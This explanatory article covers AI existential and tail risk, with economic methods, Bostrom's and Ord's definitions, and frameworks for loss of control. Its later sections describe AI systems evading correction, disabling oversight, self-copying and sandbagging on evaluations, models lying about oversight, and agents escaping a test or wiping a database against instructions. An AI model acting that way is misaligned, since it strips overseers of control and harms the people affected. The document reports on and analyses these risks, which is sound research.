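# Tail risks of losing control of civilisation to AI, and how economists reason about catastrophic probabilities

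## What a tail risk is

A tail risk is the risk of an outcome at the extreme end of a range of possible losses, such as a flood higher than any on record or the collapse of a whole banking system. The probability of such an outcome may be small or unknown. Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe that humanity could permanently lose control of its future to AI systems, and that everyone might die as a result. Economists have methods for reasoning about catastrophes of this size, many of which they developed for other dangers like climate change. A public dispute in September 2026 raised most of the questions that those methods address.

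### The dispute of September 2026

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), estimated the chance that AI kills every human: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". CBS News reported both statements in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Hubinger was speaking for himself, and he later added that the risk from today's models is low, according to the Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. He was concerned about superintelligence, meaning AI more capable than the sharpest human minds.

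Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" and that it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%. He also said that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate (NDTV, *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that "there is a 0% chance" of an AI doomsday (Hong 2026, *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*). When the podcast host Ezra Klein asked him about Hinton's range of 10–20%, Huang replied that the 10% was "not grounded on science" (Scribner 2026, *Enough predictions*).

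Some of this disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Huang's 0% referred to the years up to 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, while Hubinger was talking about a decade. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years would be about 1% a year, or a little over 4% by the end of 2030. But someone who thinks today's models are safe and later ones dangerous would put most of the 10% near the end of the decade, and could agree with Huang that the risk before 2030 is close to nothing. People also differ on which event they are estimating. P(doom) is the industry's informal name for a person's subjective probability that AI causes extinction or a similarly bad outcome. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, noted that some speakers mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse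 of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

### Expected value, utility and discounting

A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and the probabilities add up to one. For a quantity such as temperature or money lost, it is a curve that is high over common values and low over rare ones. The tails are the far ends of the curve. For losses, the tail that matters is the end with the largest losses, and it is usually described by the chance that the loss will be at least a certain size.

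The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used this method in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), reasoning that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He multiplied a world population of more than eight billion by one in a thousand, so the 0.1% is a tenth of a percentage point, not a tenth of one per cent of the existing risk. The eight million is an average over the cases where humanity dies out and where it survives, not the number of people the work would save in either case.

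Adding up money in this way ignores that a given sum matters more to someone who has little. Economists therefore convert consumption (the goods and services that people use) into utility, a measure of how much good it does them. A common formula is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), where c is consumption and γ is the risk aversion coefficient, which sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. (For γ = 1, economists use the logarithm of c instead.) With γ = 2, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of one more dollar to a quarter. The coefficient also determines how people treat gambles. With γ = 2, someone who faces even odds of living on $50,000 or $150,000 a year would accept a certain $75,000 instead, although the gamble's expected value is $100,000. The formula only compares levels of consumption among the living, so economists have to decide separately how bad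 it is to be dead.

Discounting gives future benefits less weight than present ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit one year away counts for 1/1.05 of the same benefit today, and the reduction compounds. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the economist and politician Andrew Leigh, argues that the usual rates of 3 to 5% make sense for comparing streams of income but are poorly suited to valuing the survival of future generations. Over 500 years, a 5% rate makes one life today worth about 39 billion future lives, and a 3% rate makes it worth about 2.6 million. One common reason for discounting income is that later generations will probably be richer and so need an extra dollar less, but that reason doesn't apply to their survival.

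### Thin and fat tails

Expected value depends on how quickly probabilities fall as losses grow. They fall exponentially or faster in a thin tail and more slowly in a fat tail, for example as a power law, where the probability is proportional to the size of the loss raised to a fixed negative power. The economist Martin Weitzman showed how much this matters in *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change* (2011), using the example of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He started from two probabilities consistent with the fourth assessment of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change: a 50% chance that sensitivity is at least 3°C and a 15% chance that it is at least 4.5°C.

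He then put two curves through those points. One was a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.4473. The other was a power law for the upper half of the range, with density 38.76 × S^(−3.97), where S is the sensitivity in degrees.

| Climate sensitivity of at least | Probability, normal curve (thin tail) | Probability, power law (fat tail) |
|---|---|---|
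| 3°C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.5°C | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 6°C | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 8°C | 0.0003 | 0.027 |
| 10°C | 0.0000007 | 0.014 |
| 12°C | 0.0000000003 | 0.008 |

(Weitzman's slide has 0.003 for the normal curve at 8°C, which looks like a misprint, since his formula gives 0.0003.)

At 10°C the two probabilities differ by a factor of about 20,000. On the power-law curve, each doubling of the temperature divides the probability by about eight. On the normal curve, going from 3°C to 6°C divides the probability by about 26, and going from 6°C to 12°C divides it by more than 70 million.

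Evidence about ordinary outcomes does little to show which curve is right. Weitzman also calculated the chances of different amounts of warming if greenhouse gases settled at the equivalent of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide, up from 280 before industrialisation. The two curves give almost the same chance of at least 5°C of warming, 15% for the power law and 14% for the normal curve. But the power law gives a 1.9% chance of at least 10°C, while the normal curve gives about one in 100,000.

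The choice of curve can determine the result of the calculation. Suppose, for illustration, that the harm from warming grows with the square of the temperature. Under the power law, sensitivities above 10°C account for about 31% of the expected harm from all values above 3°C, although their probability is only 1.4%. Under the normal curve, they account for less than 0.001%. If the harm grew with the cube of the temperature and had no upper limit, the expected harm under the power law would be infinite. Weitzman's dismal theorem builds on a similar comparison between how fast probabilities fall and how fast losses rise.

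### Risk and uncertainty

Weitzman could start from a scientific panel's judgement of the middle of the curve, but he said nobody knows how fat the tail of climate damage is. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty in 1921. Under risk, people can put figures on the probabilities, as a casino can for roulette or an insurer can for house fires. Under Knightian uncertainty, as the Australian Treasury lecture describes it, nobody can specify the probabilities the way an actuary would.

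Critics of Hubinger's figure argued that AI extinction belongs on the uncertain side. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, contrasted it with the chance of rain, which is estimated from physics and long weather records, and the odds of dying in a plane crash, which are estimated from a century of aviation data. She called p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, drew a similar contrast with Covid, for which epidemiologists could use earlier outbreaks and well-tested biological mechanisms. Gold accepted that technical people often attach probabilities to uncertain beliefs so they can compare them and revise them as evidence comes in. But he objected that when the public hears "10%" from an expert, they assume it is based on measurements.

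Hinton largely concedes the point about measurement. He has called his own range a gut feeling, and he defends the numbers as a way of communicating. In a Guardian interview that Common Dreams excerpted in *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*, he said that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, and that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk". Gold would rather that people gave the warning without the number. But "a serious risk" could mean one in ten or one in a million, and a government would presumably respond very differently to each.

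So Hubinger's 10% is best read as one informed person's degree of belief, and other people should give it about as much weight as they give his judgement. The lack of data counts against Huang's 0% just as much as against Hubinger's 10%, so it is no reason to prefer a low number. Someone who says the probability is zero also needs an argument.

### Three meanings of "tail risk"

People use the term "tail risk" for events that are improbable, events that are extremely severe, and events whose probability nobody can estimate precisely. These properties often occur together, so they are easy to confuse, but each can occur alone. Losing the same umbrella on three trains in a week is improbable but does little harm. Losing a house on a crumbling cliff is a disaster for its owner and may be close to certain. A company that launches a new kind of product may have no idea how likely the product is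 to fail, even if failure would cost little.

An AI catastrophe with a probability of 10% is not improbable. In Weitzman's example, the 10% point falls at about 5°C on both curves, well before they separate. The catastrophe would still be a tail risk in the sense of severity, because human extinction is the worst possible outcome measured by deaths. It would also be one in the sense that nobody can pin down its probability, since the 10% figure cannot be derived from data and well-informed people give wildly different figures.

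Huang and Hinton disagree about whether the event is also improbable. Calling it a tail risk does not settle that question, and anyone who dismisses it because tail risks are rare by definition has assumed the answer.

### Losses of degree and all-or-nothing losses

Storm damage and stock market falls range from small to very large. Small losses happen often, so an insurer or a bank can fit a curve to them and estimate how likely the large ones are, though the climate example shows that this estimate can be badly wrong far out in the tail. Extinction has no smaller versions from which to estimate its probability in this way.

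People disagree about what can be learned from smaller AI accidents. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a test at OpenAI and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* summarised the views of optimists, who point to nuclear power, population growth and the Y2K computer bug, where the predicted disasters mostly didn't happen because people fixed problems as they came up. They add that even a very strong AI would need humans to build and control things in the physical world, which would make the most dangerous attempts easy to stop. Hinton replies that if AI takes over, "you don't get a second chance". The optimists' examples support their case only if survivable failures come first and people understand them in time.

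Past predictions are also hard to use as evidence. Huang called the track record of AI doomers "horrible", and Shendruk observed that religions have predicted the end for thousands of years and always been wrong. These failures count against anyone who confidently named a date that has now passed, but they are weaker evidence about extinction in general, because people can only look back on a history in which humanity survived.

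The standard formula for the welfare of a society shows the difference between the two kinds of loss. The Australian Treasury lecture gives it as

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) u(c_t) S_t dt

where the integral runs from today into the indefinite future. E stands for expected value, ρ is the discount rate, u(c_t) is the utility of consumption at time t, and S_t equals 1 while humanity survives and 0 after extinction. In an ordinary disaster consumption falls for some years and then recovers. In an extinction S_t drops to zero and stays there.

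Suppose that utility would stay constant without a disaster and that ρ is 3% a year. The whole future is then worth about 33 years of utility at today's level. A depression that cuts utility by a fifth for ten years destroys a little under two of those years, and extinction destroys all 33. If ρ is 1%, the depression still destroys about two years, but extinction destroys 100. The discount rate therefore matters much more for a disaster that never ends than for one that ends within a decade. Leigh puts disasters that people survive but can never recover from in the same category as extinction.

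## Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk

Leigh's category, which covers both extinction and disasters with no recovery, is close to what philosophers call existential risk. Nick Bostrom introduced the term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for risks whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Hubinger's 10% was the chance of every human dying, which is only part of what this definition covers.

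### Scope and intensity

Bostrom arrived at the definition by sorting risks by scope and intensity. The scope of a risk is the group it threatens: one person, a local population, or, if the risk is global, all of humanity and its successors. A risk is endurable in intensity if its victims could recover or cope, and terminal if it would kill them or permanently cripple their lives. He gave an example for every combination except global and terminal, which he marked with an X and called existential.

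| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |
| Local | Recession in a country | Genocide |
| Personal | Theft of a car | Fatal car crash |

People can survive a terminal outcome. Bostrom's other examples include a lifetime prison sentence and permanent enslavement, so an existential disaster could leave billions of people alive. Endurable outcomes can still be severe. He classed a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as an endurable global risk because humanity could eventually recover from it, though he added that it could be terminal for the groups it persecuted.

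The probabilities in this scheme are subjective. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but Bostrom says the test was an existential risk at the time because people could not yet rule out ignition. By this standard, AI can be an existential risk even if nobody can measure the probability of catastrophe, but the classification does not show how large that probability is.

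### Existential and global catastrophes

"Global catastrophic risk" is a wider term than "existential risk". *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes a loose definition by Bostrom and Milan Ćirković, which covers any risk that might do serious damage to human well-being worldwide. Cremer and Kemp (2024) report in *Democratising Risk* that other definitions set a threshold, such as the death of 10% of the world's population. The Black Death qualifies under most of these definitions, but it was not an existential catastrophe because humanity recovered.

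*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) uses a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit to explain why recovery matters so much. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people think the biggest difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger. With today's population, the 99% war would leave about 80 million survivors. Killing them too would add little to the death toll, but it would end a history that could continue for another billion years.

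*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom set the bar for existential risk "incredibly and unnecessarily high" and so left out disasters that cause mass suffering. Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can tell which catastrophes meet the definition, because nobody knows whether a given catastrophe would permanently change humanity's course. They would rather ask how much each hazard adds to the overall chance of extinction, including by weakening society before the next hazard.

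Part of this disagreement goes away if each hazard's probability is divided between existential and recoverable outcomes, instead of the whole hazard being classed as one or the other. If nuclear war had a 10% chance of happening, and humanity had a 2% chance of never recovering from it, there would be a 0.2% chance of existential catastrophe and a 9.8% chance of a war from which humanity would recover. (These numbers are illustrative.) But Cremer and Kemp are right that nobody has a good way to estimate the 2%.

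### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. In a bang, intelligent life dies out in a fairly sudden accident or attack. In a crunch, people survive but can never develop into "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings with much longer lives and greater intellects. In a shriek, posthumanity arrives in a form that allows only a tiny part of what would have been possible and desirable, for example because one mind running on a computer has seized power. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses the things people value. Competition might cause this if it favoured beings that never played or did anything else unproductive.

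Bostrom listed badly programmed superintelligence under both bangs and shrieks. In the bang, its makers give it goals that lead it to destroy humanity. If they asked it to solve a mathematical problem, for instance, it might turn all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device. He listed eleven kinds of bang in rough order of probability and put this one fourth, behind the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In the shriek, the machine takes over and pursues its faulty goals. He also counted it as a shriek if a small group controlled the first superintelligence and used it to impose their own values on the world.

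Bostrom's wording fits a bang caused by AI awkwardly, because a superintelligence built by humans would itself be intelligent and come from Earth. If it killed everyone, Earth-originating intelligent life would go on, and the event would be existential only if the machine's future were worth much less than the one it replaced. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, deals with this by adding the word "sentient", meaning capable of feeling. But she also accepts that a takeover by machines without feelings might not be an existential catastrophe if they went on to create many beings with good lives. Most people who worry about extinction from AI presumably mean human extinction, and it would be clearer to say so.

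### Why trial and error fails

Bostrom thought that the usual way of managing danger breaks down for existential risks. His argument, with one unstated step filled in, runs as follows:

1. People learned to manage dangers such as poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error, because these happened many times.
2. Trial and error only works if someone survives the error and can do better next time.
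3. An existential disaster leaves no survivors, or leaves survivors who can never undo the damage.
4. So people have to foresee existential disasters and pay to prevent them before one has ever happened.

The argument is sound for the final disaster, but it doesn't rule out learning from smaller failures first, as optimists hope to do. Bostrom granted that small meteor impacts help us estimate the risk from large ones, but said that most of the serious existential risks have no precedent.

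Acting on foresight has its own dangers, and someone who overreacts to a false alarm may never find out that it was false. In 2002 Bostrom argued that attacking a sovereign country could be justified in an extreme case, where the country was about to develop a technology that would probably lead to everyone's death. By 2013 he was warning that governments could use speculative risks as an excuse for aggression or oppressive security measures, which could easily increase existential risk.

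### Why markets and governments do too little

Protection from existential risk is a global public good. Nobody can be excluded from it, and protecting one person doesn't leave less protection for others. Markets tend to supply too little of such goods because whoever pays gets only a small share of the benefit.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and is worth $100 billion to the people alive today. A country with 4% of the world's population gets $4 billion of the benefit, so it would be $6 billion worse off if it paid alone, even though the world would gain $90 billion. A world government could solve this problem, but Bostrom pointed out in 2013 that it would still do too little, because most of the people who would benefit may not have been born yet, and the unborn can't vote or pay. If a measure cost $200 billion and was worth $100 billion to the living and $1 trillion to later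 generations, a government that served only the living would turn it down.

Some existential risks require more international cooperation than others. Bostrom noted that any country with a space industry could build an asteroid defence that protects everyone. Giving up a dangerous line of research may require every country to take part, because a single country that continues could undo the benefit. AI looks more like the research case, since a country that holds back gains little safety if its rivals carry on.

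### Maxipok

Bostrom drew a rule of thumb from these arguments, which he called maxipok. It tells people to make an okay outcome as likely as possible, and he counted an outcome as okay if it involved no existential disaster. He meant it for people acting out of concern for humanity as a whole, and didn't claim it was always right, since people have other moral aims too.

Maxipok can be demanding. Suppose a government can either prevent a pandemic that would certainly kill 100 million people or reduce existential risk from 10% to 9.9%. By Gowers's method, the government should prevent the pandemic, because the reduction in risk would save about eight million of the people now alive on average. Under maxipok, the government should reduce the existential risk instead.

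Bostrom got this result by counting future people. If a billion people can live on Earth at a time for a billion years, there could be at least 10^16 more lives of normal length. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10^(−8), would then be worth at least a hundred million lives. Critics object to letting tiny probabilities of vast value decide everything, and Bostrom acknowledged in a note that he had not resolved the problems raised by extremely small chances.

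Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can rule out a cosmic accident destroying the Earth tomorrow, so the worst case of every action includes extinction. Under maximin, everyone should therefore act as if extinction were imminent and spend today enjoying themselves.

### Bostrom's 25%

Bostrom wrote in 2002 that setting the probability of an existential disaster lower than 25% "would be misguided", and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He called this his subjective opinion and gave no time frame for it.

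One of Bostrom's reasons was that humanity has survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years but has no such record with the technologies it is now inventing. He also warned against taking comfort from past survival, because any species able to look back on its history must have survived so far.

Bostrom also considered the absence of any sign of aliens. Some step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that colonises space must be extremely improbable, and if that step is still ahead of us, we will probably fail at it. But it could just as well be behind us, for example in the origin of life, so he thought we can infer little from this argument at present. Finally, he suspected that people find a future more plausible when it would make a good film, and so underestimate the chance of sudden extinction with no heroes. He described the broader evidence on how people misjudge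 risks as ambiguous.

These are reasons to take the risk seriously, but the 25% figure was not calculated from them. It also includes crunches, futures in which people live on but never become posthuman, although Bostrom thought these much less likely than bangs. He added that the subject would deserve serious attention even if the probability were about 1%.

In 2013 Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put the total risk for this century at 10–20%. He also gave an argument against very low numbers that doesn't depend on these estimates. Suppose an analysis puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, and a 1% chance of disaster if it does. The possibility of a mistake adds one in 100,000 to the risk, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. This is a good reason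 to doubt Huang's 0%, though it doesn't show that the true figure is anywhere near 10%.

### From extinction to lost potential

The definition changed over the next two decades. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* (Torres, 2015) describes a 2008 version of the grid that gave existential risks a transgenerational scope, covering everyone alive and all the generations that could come to exist. Bostrom's 2013 definition covers two kinds of threat: the "premature extinction" of intelligent life from Earth, and the permanent loss of most of its "potential for desirable future development".

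The word "premature" excludes extinction that comes after humanity has realised most of its potential, which would not be a catastrophe because everything dies out eventually. The word "desirable" makes explicit that someone has to judge which futures are good.

Bostrom also replaced his four classes with new ones based on technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest possible. Humanity could die out before reaching it (human extinction), survive without ever reaching it (permanent stagnation), reach it in a way that permanently wastes most of its value (flawed realisation), or reach it in good condition and be ruined later (subsequent ruination).

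The philosopher Toby Ord shortened the definition in his book *The Precipice* (2020), defining an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" (quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity*). Extinction needs no separate mention because it would destroy that potential. Ord describes three forms such a catastrophe can take: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and a dystopia with no way out. According to *Are existential risks just about humanity*, Ord counts any new kinds of moral agents that people create as part of humanity.

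Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at one in six, as AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* (2020) reported. People often mistake this for an estimate of extinction. 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, for example, described it as humanity's chance of being "extinguished this century". Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly make this mistake. Spread evenly over the century, one in six is about 0.18% a year. Hubinger's estimate is about 1% a year and covers only extinction caused by AI, so he is far more pessimistic than Ord was in 2020.

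### Three hard cases

A tyranny that took over the world and used advanced technology to make rebellion impossible would be existential under all three definitions if it lasted forever. In Bostrom's 2002 terms, it would be a crunch if it stopped technological progress and a shriek if it ruled a posthuman world. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) argued in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* that Bostrom's definition gives no clear answer if there is a small chance of escape. The takeover is the kind of event he wanted to prevent, but if people do escape, the loss wasn't permanent.

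They proposed to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Greaves turned this idea into a formula, which in its simplest version is

E(V) − E(V | C) > α [E(V) − E(V | X)]

where V is the value of the future, C is the event in question, X is the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α is a large fraction such as 0.5 or 0.9. The expression E(V | C) means the expected value given that C happens. Suppose that a free future is worth 100 and was certain before the takeover, and that both permanent tyranny and extinction are worth 0. With a 1% chance of escape, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1, so it is an existential catastrophe even if people later get lucky. With a 30% chance of escape it destroys 70% of the value, which is enough if α is 0.5 and too little if α is 0.9.

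The simple formula can wrongly count a discovery as a catastrophe. This happens if people learn after fifty years that the tyranny was inescapable from the start, because their expectations then collapse. Greaves therefore prefers a version based only on what an event causes, rather than on any information it reveals.

Suppose a war destroys industrial civilisation, billions die, and people rebuild it after 10,000 years. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this is a global catastrophe but not an existential one, because humanity recovers its potential. Ten thousand years is only 0.001% of the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable.

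Economists who discount welfare at 1% a year would reach a very different conclusion. They would assign less than one part in 10^43 of the future's value to everything after the first 10,000 years, so whether civilisation ever recovers would hardly matter to them. Bostrom noted in 2002 that his answer depends on whose welfare matters. If a good future must include most people alive today, even an eighty-year delay could be an existential disaster.

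The hardest case to classify is one where humanity lives in comfort but has handed all power to AI systems and can't take it back. If the AI systems prevent any further progress, this counts as permanent stagnation under Bostrom's 2013 definition, however happy people are. If they fill the universe with flourishing lives, Bostrom might not call it a catastrophe. Under Ord's definition, it depends on whether a future that people can't steer is a bad one to be locked into. Losing control is therefore different from suffering an existential catastrophe, and someone could think that humanity is likely to lose control without thinking that an existential catastrophe is likely.

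### The dispute over "potential"

Cremer and Kemp argue that these definitions reflect a particular view of what the future is for, based on three beliefs: that it would be valuable for people to become posthuman, that we should maximise total well-being, and that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now. Few people seem to hold all three. Under Bostrom's definition, a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress are both existential catastrophes. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular view can be true, but they think it is wrong for a small group to decide for everyone which risks are worth taking.

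Ord's definition looks more neutral because it doesn't say what humanity's potential is. He proposes that humanity first make itself safe and then take its time deciding what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can tell when humanity is safe without knowing what would count as losing its potential. The steps towards safety also involve choosing between values. Mass surveillance, for example, might stop someone from building a doomsday weapon, but it could also help a tyranny stay in power.

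Bostrom had already given his main reply in 2013. He argued that if we are unsure what the future is for, we should keep our options open, and that existential catastrophes close them off. He also pointed out that people can have other reasons to prevent such catastrophes, like loyalty to projects that earlier generations began. He admitted that the concept is partly a value judgement, but compared it to "democracy", which people can apply to clear cases without settling every dispute about what it means.

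A definition without value judgements would have to be much narrower. Greaves notes that the only such definitions proposed so far are about extinction, so they leave out permanent tyranny. Philosophers disagree even about how bad extinction would be, since some think it is no loss to people who never come to exist. Cremer and Kemp would accept a narrower subject, and want researchers to study the causes of extinction and global catastrophe separately from the question of which futures are good.

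Bostrom's reply works well for extinction and permanent tyranny, which would prevent almost anything people might want from the future. It works less well for stagnation, because people who would be content with today's technology would lose nothing they care about. Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommend that people say "extinction risk" when they mean extinction. This advice is especially good for AI forecasts, because someone who thinks human extinction has a 10% chance might think it far more likely that humanity will live comfortably but no longer control its future.

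## What losing control of civilisation to AI means

Researchers use "loss of control" for events ranging from a program ignoring an instruction to the end of human influence over the future. Humanity loses control of civilisation only in the most extreme cases, when people can no longer decide where society is heading and have no realistic way to regain that power.

### Three definitions

In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. The resulting document, *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), defines loss of control as advanced AI running outside human control, with people having "no clear path to regaining control". The definition includes people passively giving up control as well as AI systems actively undermining it.

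The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by 29 governments, describes loss of control as a situation in which general-purpose AI is "outside of anyone's control" and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Its chapter on this covers active loss of control. The report discusses over-reliance on AI separately, as a risk to human autonomy.

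Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, wrote *The Loss of Control Playbook* because they thought existing definitions were too vague for governments to act on. They sort loss-of-control events by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop the harm once it starts).

| Source | What has happened | Can people regain control? | Routes covered |
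|---|---|---|---|
| *The Singapore Consensus* | Advanced AI operates outside human control | No clear path | Active and passive |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | General-purpose AI operates outside anyone's control | Only at extreme cost, or never | Mainly active |
| Stix and colleagues, "bounded" loss | AI causes great damage | Yes, perhaps at great cost | Gradual disempowerment left out |
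| Stix and colleagues, "strict" loss | AI causes the worst possible, permanent damage | No | Gradual disempowerment left out |

"No clear path" describes what people can see at the time, while "extremely costly or impossible" describes how hard recovery actually is. In one of the playbook's scenarios, an AI security system spreads through American government, banking and health care, treats slow human decisions as a danger, and locks out the administrators. Engineers pull systems offline, but the program has embedded itself in firmware and backups, so recovery is slow. During the lockout nobody has a clear path to regaining control, though recovery later proves possible at enormous cost.

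The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a much lower threshold for loss of control, referring to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read literally, this covers a coding agent that wiped a company's database after its users told it to change nothing, and a shopping agent that bought something when its user had asked only for the cheapest price. Stix and colleagues doubt that the code's drafters meant to include such cases, because the code treats loss of control as a risk with a significant impact on the whole EU market.

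### Degrees of loss and their prices

Stix and colleagues call an event a deviation if it does limited harm and people can easily stop it. They draw the line between deviation and bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of economic damage. This figure is based on a 2011 American assessment of national risks, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national event if it cost at least $1 billion. Stix and colleagues adjusted that threshold for inflation. They draw the line between bounded and strict loss at existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, with human extinction as the main example.

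A review of 130 works examined what researchers mean by "loss of control". It found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions, 12 of which were concrete enough to price. Of those 12, eight involved bounded losses and four ended in extinction.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | How the team reached it |
|---|---|---|
| AI hacks financial systems and steals money | $3 billion | The scenario speaks of "billions of dollars" |
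| AI email assistant makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.3 billion a year | Medical costs if anxiety disorders rise by one percentage point among American adults |
| AI causes blackouts in the US and EU | $2.26 trillion | 5–15% of electricity demand goes unmet for three months |
| AI drones set off a conflict with China | $5.5 trillion | Average of two estimates for a war over Taiwan |
| AI security system paralyses American infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Damage from two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country |
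| AI helps terrorists release biological weapons | $14.4 trillion | Cost of Covid-19 |
| People shut down a runaway network of automated companies | $16.7 trillion | World output falls 15%, as in the Great Depression |
| AI releases a pandemic as deadly as the Black Death | $120 trillion | 25–35% of people die, at $50,000 each |
| Extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | Average of two methods |

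For extinction, the team averaged two estimates of the loss, one counting only lives and the other only property. The first is Richard Posner's 2004 estimate of $600 trillion, which puts the value of a statistical life at $50,000. (This value is what people pay for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut.) The second is the world's total wealth, $487 trillion, on the grounds that all of it would be lost if nobody were left.

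The result depends heavily on the dollar value assigned to each life. At $50,000 per life, $600 trillion corresponds to 12 billion lives, but eight billion people would be valued at only $400 trillion. At $1 million per life, those eight billion people would be valued at $8,000 trillion.

Neither method puts much value on the future. At $50,000 a life, a disaster that killed 99% of eight billion people would be a loss of $396 trillion, and killing the remaining 1% would add only $4 trillion. Parfit and Bostrom thought the deaths of the last 1% mattered far more than that.

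The prices are also a poor measure of persistence. Published scenarios rarely gave enough detail to measure it separately, so the team used the same cost figure for both severity and persistence. A short disaster and a lasting one get the same score if they cost the same. A rich and peaceful world that AI systems ran forever would show hardly any economic damage, so it would count as a deviation on this scale.

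The playbook avoids that result by leaving out any outcome that is good for people, as well as gradual disempowerment, which the team considered too uncertain. But two of its four extinction scenarios come from Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith, who were arguing about humanity permanently losing power. Dung thought extinction was the most likely form this would take, and Carlsmith called it one salient route.

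Stix and colleagues acknowledge that economic cost is an imperfect measure and that their boundaries aren't exact. The figures are good enough to distinguish a large theft from a global pandemic, but much too rough for deciding how much to spend on prevention. The team also didn't estimate how likely any of the scenarios is.

### The active route

In active loss of control, an AI system works against the people who try to correct it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this requires a system with dangerous capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. The argument can be set out in six steps:

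1. Developers build a system that can make long plans and carry them out on its own.
2. Training leaves the system with a goal that its developers didn't intend.
3. Avoiding correction helps the system reach that goal, because people would otherwise retrain it or switch it off.
4. Tests fail to reveal the problem.
5. Companies or governments give the system access to money, computers or infrastructure.
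6. The system disables oversight or copies itself elsewhere, and people can't contain it.

Researchers have seen the second step in simple systems. In one experiment, they trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers any better.

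The third step doesn't require an AI to hate humans or want to survive. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) explain that resources and continued operation can help a system reach many different goals, even if it doesn't value them for their own sake. They add that this doesn't show that every capable AI will seek power, since that depends on how people build and constrain it.

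There is also laboratory evidence for the fourth and sixth steps. Some models scored lower than usual on tests of dangerous abilities after researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions. Others disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it, but researchers had told those models to achieve their goal "at all costs", which makes the result less surprising.

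Sceptics object that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour before it gets far. A system would have to combine deception, planning and self-copying over a long period in the real world, where one visible mistake could give it away. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems could not do this; for example, they could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls current capabilities insufficient.

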